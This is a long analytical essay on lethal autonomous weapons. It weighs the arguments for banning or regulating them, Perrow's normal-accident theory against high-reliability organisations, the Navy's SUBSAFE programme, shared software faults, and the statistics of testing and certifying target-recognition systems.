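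Some tasks avoid Roff's problem because no civilians are present. Maciek Zając, a philosopher who opposes a universal ban, gives the example of uncrewed fighters that attack only aircraft inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, argues that everyone aboard an enemy aircraft there is a lawful target, since crews in long-range air combat have no practical way to surrender short of bailing out. Limiting the weapons to this airspace would help protect civilians, but allied pilots could still be shot down, as they were by Patriot batteries in 2003. Zając accepts that a malfunction could carry the weapon outside the zone, but replies that any weapon is a problem in the wrong place.

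Comparing an autonomous robot with a frightened infantryman also leaves out an important alternative, a robot under human control. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has long campaigned for a ban, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that such robots could often be just as effective. The operator sits somewhere safe and has no need to shoot first. Much of the restraint that Arkin hopes for comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and an army can do that while leaving the decision to fire with a person. Full autonomy adds speed and the ability to fight without a radio link.

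### Error rates and the number of attacks

Even a weapon that errs less often than people could do more harm, because commanders might use it more. Suppose that human-controlled weapons hit the wrong target in 2 of every 100 attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 1 of every 100. Suppose also that commanders use the autonomous weapon ten times as often because it is cheap and risks no crew. They would then make 1,000 attacks instead of 100 and hit the wrong target 10 times instead of 2, even though the error rate had halved.

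The number of mistakes is the number of attacks multiplied by the error rate. If each mistake does the same amount of harm, a machine with half the human error rate reduces total harm only if commanders launch fewer than twice as many attacks as they would without it. For a machine with a tenth of the human rate, the limit is ten times as many.

The numbers are invented, but more attacks are a realistic worry. At Minab, software had already shortened the slowest part of planning. Wallach (2017) makes the same point about whole wars in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, writing that saving one's own soldiers is an obvious moral good but also makes a war easier to start. Zając disputes this, arguing that governments that fear casualties have other reasons for restraint, and that those that do not care about them would not change their behaviour.

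The example also leaves out what the extra attacks achieve. The machines hit 892 more of their intended targets than people would have. If those attacks replaced artillery barrages or shortened the war, fewer civilians might die despite the eight additional mistakes, but more would die if the attacks only added to the killing. Neither the error rate per attack nor the total number of errors shows which would happen.

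Wallach expects that benchmarks for accidents in combat would be hard to collect and would convince few people, although realistic simulations might show machines outperforming humans. Gubrud calls it "endlessly debatable" whether the weapons or a ban on them would be deadlier if everything else stayed the same, and rests the case for a ban mainly on the danger of an arms race.

The premise that human control does less harm is unproven as a general claim. It is plausible for attacks on people in places where civilians live, but probably false for last-second defence against missiles, because people react too slowly.

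### Could anyone check compliance with a ban?

A ban also has to change what states do. Wallach, who supports a ban, acknowledges that this is difficult because the difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code or a switch. A state could remove the code before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

Roff answers that states have banned weapons in difficult circumstances before. They prohibited blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war, and chemical weapons with the support of scientists and the chemical industry. The 1995 treaty on blinding lasers has no inspectors and relies on governments, journalists and aid organisations to notice violations and shame the violators.

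Wallach thinks the ban on blinding lasers is a poor model for a ban on autonomous weapons. A blinding laser is easy to define, and its use is fairly easy to prove afterwards. Autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a wound from an autonomous drone looks like a wound from a piloted one. The strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 only partly supports this view. Ukrainian investigators found evidence of autonomy in the wreckage, but a state that wanted to hide the feature could encrypt the computer and fit an antenna.

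Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann have suggested that states use cryptography to prove their compliance. Each weapon would keep a record of the operator's command for every attack, and the state would lodge a digital fingerprint of that record with a treaty body. The record itself could stay secret unless a dispute arose, when inspectors could ask for it and use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it. The scheme could not detect a weapon that a state had left out of the system. It would also show only that somebody gave a command, so a record of that kind from Minab might have looked entirely in order.

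The ban on chemical weapons is a more useful precedent because it has survived violations. Wallach observes that Iraq's and Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead other states to adopt them. So a ban can restrain most states without restraining all of them. However, well-equipped armies have usually found that they can do without poison gas. Autonomy could be much harder to give up, since a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals. Santos fears that a ban would drive development into secret laboratories.

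These objections support regulation less than its advocates tend to assume. A rule that a weapon must stop after an hour, or must never attack people, is also implemented mostly in software and would be just as hard for foreign inspectors to check. The important difference is that a state has more reason of its own to follow a safety rule that protects its pilots than a ban that would leave it weaker than its enemy.

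Rules on use have a weakness too, because armies stretch them. Human Rights Watch notes that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe lawful attacks on isolated desert targets, and that armies then used the weapons in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The warning applies to Zając's closed airspace, because a state that buys uncrewed fighters for a war between air forces will still have them when it next fights an insurgency. A complete ban would prevent that if states complied.

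Unlike regulation, a ban stops weapons from gradually being put to worse uses, but it also gives states more reason to cheat. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger. The answer probably differs between weapons that target people and weapons that shoot down missiles, because many armed forces already depend on missile defences.

### Permanent ban, partial ban or moratorium

An argument from malfunction depends on the state of technology, so even if it succeeds today, it may fail once engineers build a weapon that makes far fewer mistakes. It therefore supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban. Arkin has supported a moratorium on these grounds while opposing a ban.

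Roff argues against waiting to see whether machines acquire good judgement. If they ever do, it would be only after a long and dangerous period of machines with limited intelligence and little judgement, so development could be unsafe even if the final product were safe. This is a serious objection to learning by deployment. It is weaker against a state that keeps its prototypes on test ranges, although armies at war tend not to wait for testing to finish, as Russia and Ukraine have shown.

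The argument is also stronger for some weapons than for others. Wallach uses the ordinary definition of risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. A fault that makes a machine gun fire at the wrong person is terrible, but the same fault in a submarine with nuclear missiles could kill millions. An error rate that some governments would accept in the gun would be intolerable in the submarine. Wallach would therefore start with the weapons that almost nobody wants, such as autonomous launchers of nuclear weapons, and build from there to the case for a broad ban. Guns and missiles that defend against incoming missiles would be exceptions, and improvements in technology could justify more exceptions.

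A ban with exceptions that grow as machines improve is close to a licensing system. The remaining difference is that a weapon nobody has yet examined would be illegal under Wallach's plan, but legal under most systems of regulation unless it broke a rule.

### Dignity and responsibility

If engineers built a weapon that never attacked the wrong person, the argument from malfunction would no longer apply, but many campaigners would still want a ban on other grounds.

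Wallach calls offensive autonomous weapons *mala in se* (evil in themselves) and compares them to biological weapons. On this view, only a moral agent, someone who can answer for the decision, may decide to kill a human being. Other campaigners argue from dignity that killing people by machine treats them as less than human, even if they are soldiers and the machine selects the correct targets. Gubrud thinks people can reject such killing on principle, without scientific or legal proof that machines do it badly.

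Zając finds the dignity argument empty because a combatant is trying to kill people, and an attacker who obeys the law of war already shows that combatant all the respect the situation allows. Asking for more, such as mercy, would help enemy soldiers at the expense of those they endanger. Zając also suspects that people who find the argument persuasive are picturing unlawful killings. Better accident statistics will not settle this disagreement, which is about whether a lawful attack can wrong its victim merely because no person decided on it.

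The argument from responsibility comes in two versions, and perfect reliability would answer one of them. Human Rights Watch is concerned with unlawful harm that nobody has to answer for. A crime requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine has no state of mind. Neither the commander nor the programmer ordered the particular attack, and both may have been unable to foresee it. Civil claims would often fail too, because the law protects governments and many of their suppliers. But a weapon that never caused unlawful harm would leave nothing to answer for. Wallach objects to handing the decision to something that cannot bear responsibility, whatever it then decides, so perfect reliability would not answer that version.

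Human control makes it easier to name a responsible person, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be named. People ran every stage of the strike on Minab, but the Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days later the American government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings.

These grounds would also lead to different bans. Concern about dignity applies to weapons that kill people, and gives little reason to ban a naval gun that shoots at missiles. The risk of malfunction is a reason to ban the gun as well, because it could hit an airliner or a friendly jet. A treaty against weapons that target people would satisfy many who argue from dignity, but it would still permit air-defence systems like the Patriot, despite the risk of malfunction.

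### Who has to prove what

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions does not exist, so the answer depends on who has to produce it. Each side tends to assign that job to the other. Human Rights Watch considers it unwise to assume that the technology will one day comply with the law. Wallach would require anyone who wants an exception to a ban to ensure that the weapon is controllable and that its users will be accountable.

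Zając divides the burden of proof, and for any particular weapon places it on those who want to use it. They must show that the weapon can comply with the law of war, in rigorous tests that realistically reproduce the conditions of its intended use. Zając suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail such tests, and that for a time all of them might. Armies and manufacturers would then press for easier tests, and Zając wants ethicists to resist that pressure. For any one weapon, this is close to what Wallach asks.

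The two disagree about banning the whole class. Zając reads many ban advocates as claiming that no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, a claim that one counterexample, such as the fighters in closed airspace, is enough to refute. For every other objection, Zając places the burden of proof on those who want the ban, because they are asking threatened countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea to give up a means of defence. Their reasons must therefore be as weighty as a government's duty to protect its citizens. Zając thinks that worries about nuclear stability, terrorism and more frequent wars are weighty enough in principle, but that nobody has shown that a universal ban is the remedy.

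This division is fair to the claim that all autonomous weapons are necessarily unlawful. It is less fair to the argument from malfunction. People who make that argument can accept that some of the weapons would be harmless and still hold that more people will die if armies own such weapons than if they are banned, so one example of a harmless weapon does not refute them. Zając also admits that the military value of the weapons remains "somewhat speculative", but then assumes a large advantage for the purposes of the discussion, which means ban advocates would have to outweigh a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

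A more even division of the burden of proof would require each side to prove what it is best placed to prove. Armed forces and manufacturers have the weapons, the test ranges and the classified records, so they should have to show how often a given weapon malfunctions. Campaigners should have to explain why states would obey a ban and why it should cover weapons that pass the tests, neither of which requires that data. So far they have explained neither well enough to justify a permanent ban on all lethal autonomous weapons.

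## Are accidents in complex weapons inevitable?

The case for a ban begins with the premise that autonomous weapons will sometimes attack the wrong people. The best-known reason to think that engineers cannot prevent this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the structure of some technologies makes serious accidents inevitable, however careful their designers and operators are. Other researchers replied that well-run organisations have used dangerous machines for decades with hardly any accidents.

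### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if there is "no slack or buffer or give" between its parts (Perrow, quoted by UNIDIR), so trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in.

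When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine into something nobody foresaw, faster than the operators can understand it. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it follows from the way the system works, though such accidents can still be rare. Complexity alone need not be dangerous. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to sort out whatever goes wrong.

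The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Scharre reconstructs from Perrow's account. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but its core stayed hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

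The first failures happened within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one, and they made mistakes in the meantime. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

The control room already had about 2,000 alarms, and Perrow thought that extra safeguards could not remove the risk, partly because each one adds parts that can interact in new ways. He also did not believe that an organisation could meet the demands of both tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling calls for central control and prepared instructions, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, because the instructions will not cover what has happened.

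Perrow saw only three choices for systems that could fail catastrophically: live with the risk, shut them down or redesign them radically. His theory does not necessarily imply a ban, because a redesign that gives people more time to react would also address the risk.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California began studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than their work would suggest. Their main examples were American air traffic control and the flight decks of the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They concluded that an organisation can be highly reliable if its leaders put safety first, its people are experts who practise constantly, and everyone looks for small failures and learns from them. Senior people must also make the decisions in normal times but hand them over in an emergency to whoever knows the equipment best. If this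 transfer of authority works, it solves the organisational problem that Perrow considered insoluble.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, set the two theories side by side in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). UNIDIR reprints the comparison, and these are its main points:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can organisations prevent serious accidents? | Yes, with good design and management | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
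| How important is safety to them? | It comes first | It competes with other aims |
| Do backups help? | Yes, they make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They often cause accidents, by adding complexity and encouraging risks |
| Does training prepare people? | Yes, if it is constant and includes simulations | Not for events that nobody has imagined |
| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error | Badly, because people deny responsibility and misreport events |

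Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He expected the optimists' theory to explain why no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he reluctantly sided with Perrow after finding a long series of close calls in the records. In 1979, for example, a training tape left in a computer led officers at the North American air defence headquarters to believe for a time that a Soviet attack had begun. In 1980 a faulty chip caused a similar alarm, and officers told the president's national security adviser that 2,200 missiles were on their way.

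Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the same close calls can show either how lucky people were or how well the defences worked. They find faults in both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet both have very good accident records. He put manufacturing in the safest class, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that the classification might be circular, because an industry's low accident rate could have influenced the judgement that it was loosely coupled.

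The optimists' evidence has a similar weakness. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with few links between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers also had slack, at least in peacetime, when the researchers visited, because crews could delay aircraft or send them elsewhere. On this view, coupling is mostly a design choice, and loosening it makes a system slower or less efficient.

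Some accidents that look normal in Perrow's sense were also foreseeable. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives the example of a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Ding blames the distance between the contractors who write military software and the soldiers who use it. That distance can be reduced, for example by having soldiers try early versions.

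In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Ding's explanation also fits this case better than Perrow's, because both technical faults had already shown up in testing or training. Nine days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 after a false missile track and a misunderstood firing mode, which is closer to a normal accident.

### Complexity and coupling in autonomous weapons

UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to have both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. Even the people who run a trained neural network do not fully understand why it behaves as it does, and after launch there may be nobody who can intervene. Military needs also leave less room to correct errors, since a commander may prefer radio silence to the ability to call a weapon off. Nor will a commander want a weapon so predictable that the enemy can anticipate what it will do.

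Complex weapons contain so much software that errors are nearly certain. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), rigorous checking has in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has 24 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain between 2,400 and 12,000 errors. Most may never matter, but the programmers cannot know in advance which will.

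Autonomous weapons may also interact with the enemy's weapons in ways that neither side has tested. A similar interaction between automated trading programs contributed to a fall of nearly 10 per cent in American share prices within minutes on 6 May 2010. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices drop too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides in a war.

Scharre argues that the slack in a weapon system comes mainly from people. The American HARM missile, for example, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has chosen, while the Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive on any enemy radar it finds. If both had the same flaw in their seekers, the Harpy would be more likely to hit the wrong target because it searches a larger area for longer. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone with several missiles. If it chose its own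 targets, it could repeat a mistake until it ran out of missiles, whereas an operator who had to approve each shot could stop it after the first.

This argument supports limits on flight time, search area and the number of shots at least as much as it supports a ban. Such limits would loosen the coupling, as dividing airspace into sectors does in air traffic control. They are least useful for guns that shoot down missiles, because those guns must fire without delay.

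### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The US Navy's submarines are a difficult case for Perrow's theory. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes the most likely sequence. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then blocked the system that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks so the submarine could surface.

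The Navy had received a warning at Thresher's last overhaul, when inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of this kind with a new ultrasonic method and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, the submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints.

Within two months the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE. It aims only to keep the hull watertight and make sure that a flooded submarine can recover. Every part that matters for this must pass checks on its design, material, manufacture and testing. The Navy traces materials back to their source, and workers sign for their work. The Navy cannot certify a submarine without such records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", in Sullivan's words. Auditors inspect the shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. The engineers who set the standards are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

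The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. NAVSEA, the command that runs the SUBSAFE programme, reports in *USS Thresher* (2023) that the Navy has since lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which had not been certified under the programme. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years after Thresher, so luck cannot explain the difference. Some of the improvement might have come without the programme, because the earlier figure includes much older and cruder boats.

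SUBSAFE has not eliminated accidents. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain and was badly damaged, but it got home. The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) reports that officials credited SUBSAFE with the submarine's survival. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people in the programme complacent and that they had begun to treat binding standards as goals.

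#### Could armies copy it for autonomous weapons?

Armies could copy much of the paperwork and the organisation. They could trace every version of a weapon's software and the data used to train it, and give an office that is not responsible for the budget the power to refuse to certify a weapon with gaps in its records. They could also choose a similarly narrow goal, such as ensuring that a weapon never fires outside a set area.

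Certifying that a weapon attacks only the right targets would be much harder than certifying that a vessel is watertight. Inspectors can measure whether a joint leaks, but they have no comparable test for whether a man in a field is a fighter. Weapons also face enemies who will repeatedly exploit any flaw they find. In *Army of None*, Scharre adds that high-reliability organisations learn from daily practice, while armies spend most of their time at peace and cannot rehearse a real war. A vessel also has a trained crew aboard to deal with unexpected events, whereas a fully autonomous weapon has no crew to respond when they happen.

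Submarines and drones also differ in incentives and costs. Many of the people who design and manage American submarines join the first sea trials, so their own safety depends on the joints. Nobody rides in a drone, and the people it hits by mistake may be strangers to those who design and manage it. SUBSAFE-style records would be a small part of a submarine's price but could be a large part of a mass-produced drone's.

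The Navy's Aegis ships show that good practice can help prevent accidents but can easily slip. In *Army of None*, Scharre called them a success because nearly 30 years had passed without another disaster like that of the Vincennes. Aegis crews write their own rules for automatic fire and test them with the weapons disabled, and only the captain can authorise their use. But in 2024 the Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down an American jet. Supporters of high-reliability theory can blame the crew's lack of practice with the carrier group, and Perrow's followers can answer that, given enough years, some crew will lapse.

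### When identical weapons fail together

People rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment, and Scharre argues that this protects an army that relies on human judgement. But identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is normally present in all.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 weapons, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful engagement. If the faults are independent, such as a different worn part in each weapon, the army should expect one wrongful engagement on average. The chance of none is about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million.

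Suppose that the weapons share a software error, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they meet conditions that trigger it in every weapon at once. The expected number of wrongful engagements is still one, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance of no wrongful engagements and a 0.1 per cent chance of 1,000. Ten or more wrongful engagements are about 10,000 times as likely as before.

The shared fault is also harder to learn from. If the army repeats the operation many times, independent faults produce about one error each time, and the army will soon notice and withdraw the weapons. With the shared fault, the army may see hundreds of perfect operations, come to trust the weapon, and then lose control of all 1,000 weapons at once.

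In 2007, eight F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific on their first deployment there when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. All eight lost navigation and some communications. They got back by following their tanker aircraft, which used an older computer system that kept working.

Most real fleets would fall between the two extremes. Weapons in different places encounter different conditions, and a flaw does harm only where something triggers it. The Gettysburg's identification equipment had a software fault that affected ships across the fleet, but only the Gettysburg shot at its own side's jets that night. People's errors are not fully independent either. If people work from the same false database entry, as the planners of the 1999 embassy bombing did, they can all approve the same wrong target.

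### Inevitable accidents and tolerable rates

An accident can be inevitable over many uses of a weapon and still be very unlikely in any one of them. If each use carries a chance *p* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is. Suppose armies use a weapon 1,000 times a year. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of an accident within the first year is about 63 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, it takes 1,000 years to reach the same chance. Accidents are inevitable with both weapons, but few people would object to both equally.

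Perrow's theory does not give a value for *p*. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, yet they crash so rarely that hardly anyone wants to ban them. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues observe in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people increasingly see international rules for these weapons as a form of risk management. But hidden interactions make *p* hard to estimate in advance, as Scharre stresses, so an army may sincerely believe that it is one in a million when it is one in a thousand.

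Uncertainty about the failure rate matters most when a single failure would be intolerable, as with nuclear weapons, or when one fault can affect a large fleet that nobody can recall. It matters much less for a weapon that flies for a few minutes, carries one warhead and searches an empty stretch of sea. An army could also limit the worst case. If it had 1,000 weapons and never had more than 50 active at once, a shared fault could cause at most 50 wrongful engagements before somebody had a chance to stop the rest. But the army would have to give up attacking with all 1,000 together, and it may have bought that many in order to do so.

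## Can testing show that an autonomous weapon is safe enough?

Missy Cummings, an engineer who prefers certification to a ban, proposed in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that armies be allowed to use autonomous offensive weapons only if objective and rigorous tests show that they perform better than people in similar circumstances. Tests can support such a certificate for a narrow task if the tolerable failure rate is not very low and the tests resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, but both conditions are hard to meet.

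### Cummings's certification proposal

Cummings divides the choice of a target into two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior person decides that a particular target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the design layer, a certifying body establishes that the weapon can recognise that target and respond to changes on the battlefield with better odds of success than a human. Manufacturers and armed forces would carry the burden of proof, and American manufacturers would lose their current legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

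The design layer is harder when the target moves. Planners usually have days or weeks to study a fixed building like the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which an American bomber hit by mistake in 1999. The pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 had to identify moving aircraft under time pressure.

Cummings thinks machines already beat pilots at hitting fixed, well-mapped targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike within metres of its aim point by matching the ground below to digital maps, without any machine learning. For moving or unexpected targets, she judged in 2019 that computer vision was "deeply flawed" and people had to stay in control. She showed a network misidentifying a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, such as on their sides, which are common on a battlefield. But she did not think this would always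 be so, and argued that armies would be obliged to use machines that proved better than people.

The Tomahawk is a weak precedent for certifying autonomous weapons. A person selects its target, so it is not autonomous under the American directive. Certifying the missile also does not prevent mistakes in the strategic layer. When American cruise missiles hit the school at Minab in 2026, the known errors were in the target data and the checks on it.

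### What recognition systems achieve

In recent tests, systems scored very well in familiar conditions and much worse elsewhere. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a modern neural network on a standard set of synthetic aperture radar images of ten military vehicles. This type of radar produces images of the ground at night and through cloud. The network named the right vehicle 99 per cent of the time. Shaya then trained and tested it on images with the vehicle blanked out. Using only the ground around the vehicle, the network was still right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

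The same study used a newer set of images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in several places. A network trained on simple scenes scored 96.8 per cent on other images from those scenes but only 22.8 per cent in new ones. Training and testing it on the vehicle alone raised its score in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of its errors. An old, possibly apocryphal story describes the same kind of mistake, in a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

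Accuracy also fell when the viewing angle changed. When the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in the training images, average accuracy was 57 per cent, and at 45 degrees it was 26 per cent. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle.

Detectors that use ordinary cameras have similar trouble. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran publicly available detectors on new footage of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle". The best one came close to 30 per cent average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. On a stricter version of the score, none got above 10 per cent for small objects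 seen from the air. Some of the lost points came from harmless errors, such as finding a tank but leaving its gun barrel outside the box. Larger models did better, but they are harder to run on a weapon that has only a small onboard computer.

In another test, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave a general-purpose image model 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had no extra training for the task. It sorted 81 per cent of the vehicles correctly in one video and 88 per cent in another, but only 45 per cent in the third. Accuracy varied with video quality.

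These public models had little or no military training, so an arms manufacturer could probably do better. Developers are trying to improve performance with better data. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. Others generate artificial pictures of military vehicles in varied terrain and weather, as in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026). But in September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН still reported, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that AI could help drones recognise targets under jamming but could not fully replace the operator. Cummings's verdict is out of date for familiar scenes, but the published evidence still supports it for unfamiliar ones.

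### How many trials a claim needs

If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent and resemble real use, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small. So *n* clean trials support only the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

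To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Three hundred trials without a failure, which would be a lot for a large missile, support only a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100. Cummings puts the price of a Tomahawk at about $1 million, so 30,000 live shots with a similar missile would cost $30 billion. Testers can avoid most of this expense by carrying the missile's sensor on an aircraft or replaying recorded images, but then they are testing only part of the weapon.

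A trial also has to give the weapon a chance to make the mistake in question. Thirty thousand attacks on tanks in an empty desert would not show how often the weapon attacks ambulances. To measure that, testers need to include an ambulance, or something else the weapon should leave alone, in each trial.

#### Driverless cars and the comparison with people

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this kind of calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they were as safe, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

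Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, so a useful comparison takes longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference with 95 per cent confidence, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles, or about seven years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Companies have since gathered much of their evidence from cars already in service.

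Cummings's standard creates the same difficulty for weapons. Suppose people attack the wrong target in 2 per cent of cases and the weapon does so in 1.6 per cent, which is also a 20 per cent improvement. Showing this difference with the same confidence would take more than 6,000 trials, even if testers knew the human error rate exactly. Nobody does, so testers would have to put people through the trials too. A weapon that was far better than people would need far fewer trials.

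#### The limits of testing software

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing is a poor way to confirm very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software for uses such as flight control, where the permitted chance of failure may be one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

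Fixing errors as they appear does not avoid the problem, because the common ones show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the errors found in one experimental program and estimated that finding the last one that mattered would take 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. It also shows that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000, if nothing else is known about it.

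Most autonomous weapons do not need one-in-a-billion reliability. An airliner's software runs for millions of hours with passengers aboard, while a small drone may fly for 20 minutes and attack once. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, partly because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from faults. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

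As an exception, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing even the one-in-a-billion claim takes little more than a year if a system receives only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. This could help with testing a weapon's recognition software, since a computer can replay recorded encounters much faster than they happened. But testers need to know the right answer for every encounter, and they soon run out of recordings that differ from one another.

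### Why the trials may not represent war

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A change of terrain alone can make the prediction wrong, as the new scenes did for Shaya's radar network.

Testers can also overestimate how many independent trials they have. The footage that Liezenga and colleagues used contained 3,316 frames, but they came from 80 videos, and frames from one video look much alike. No failures in 3,316 independent trials would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,100, while no failures in 80 would support only a rate below about 1 in 27. The right figure for such footage is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 1 in 27 if each video shows a single scene.

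An enemy can deliberately make test results unrepresentative of combat. For example, a weapon might fail in only one of every 10,000 randomly chosen test situations, because a certain pattern of painted stripes makes it mistake a bus for a tank. If the enemy discovers the pattern, it can paint the stripes on every bus, and the failure rate from the trials will no longer predict the rate in combat. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists deliberate interference, jamming and changes in the target's pose among the conditions that radar recognition must withstand.

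Software updates cause a different problem, because the trials tested only the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after each update. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small change to ordinary code doesn't affect the rest, but retraining a neural network may change its response to any picture. An army that updates its drones every month would have one month to repeat the 30,000 trials after each update.

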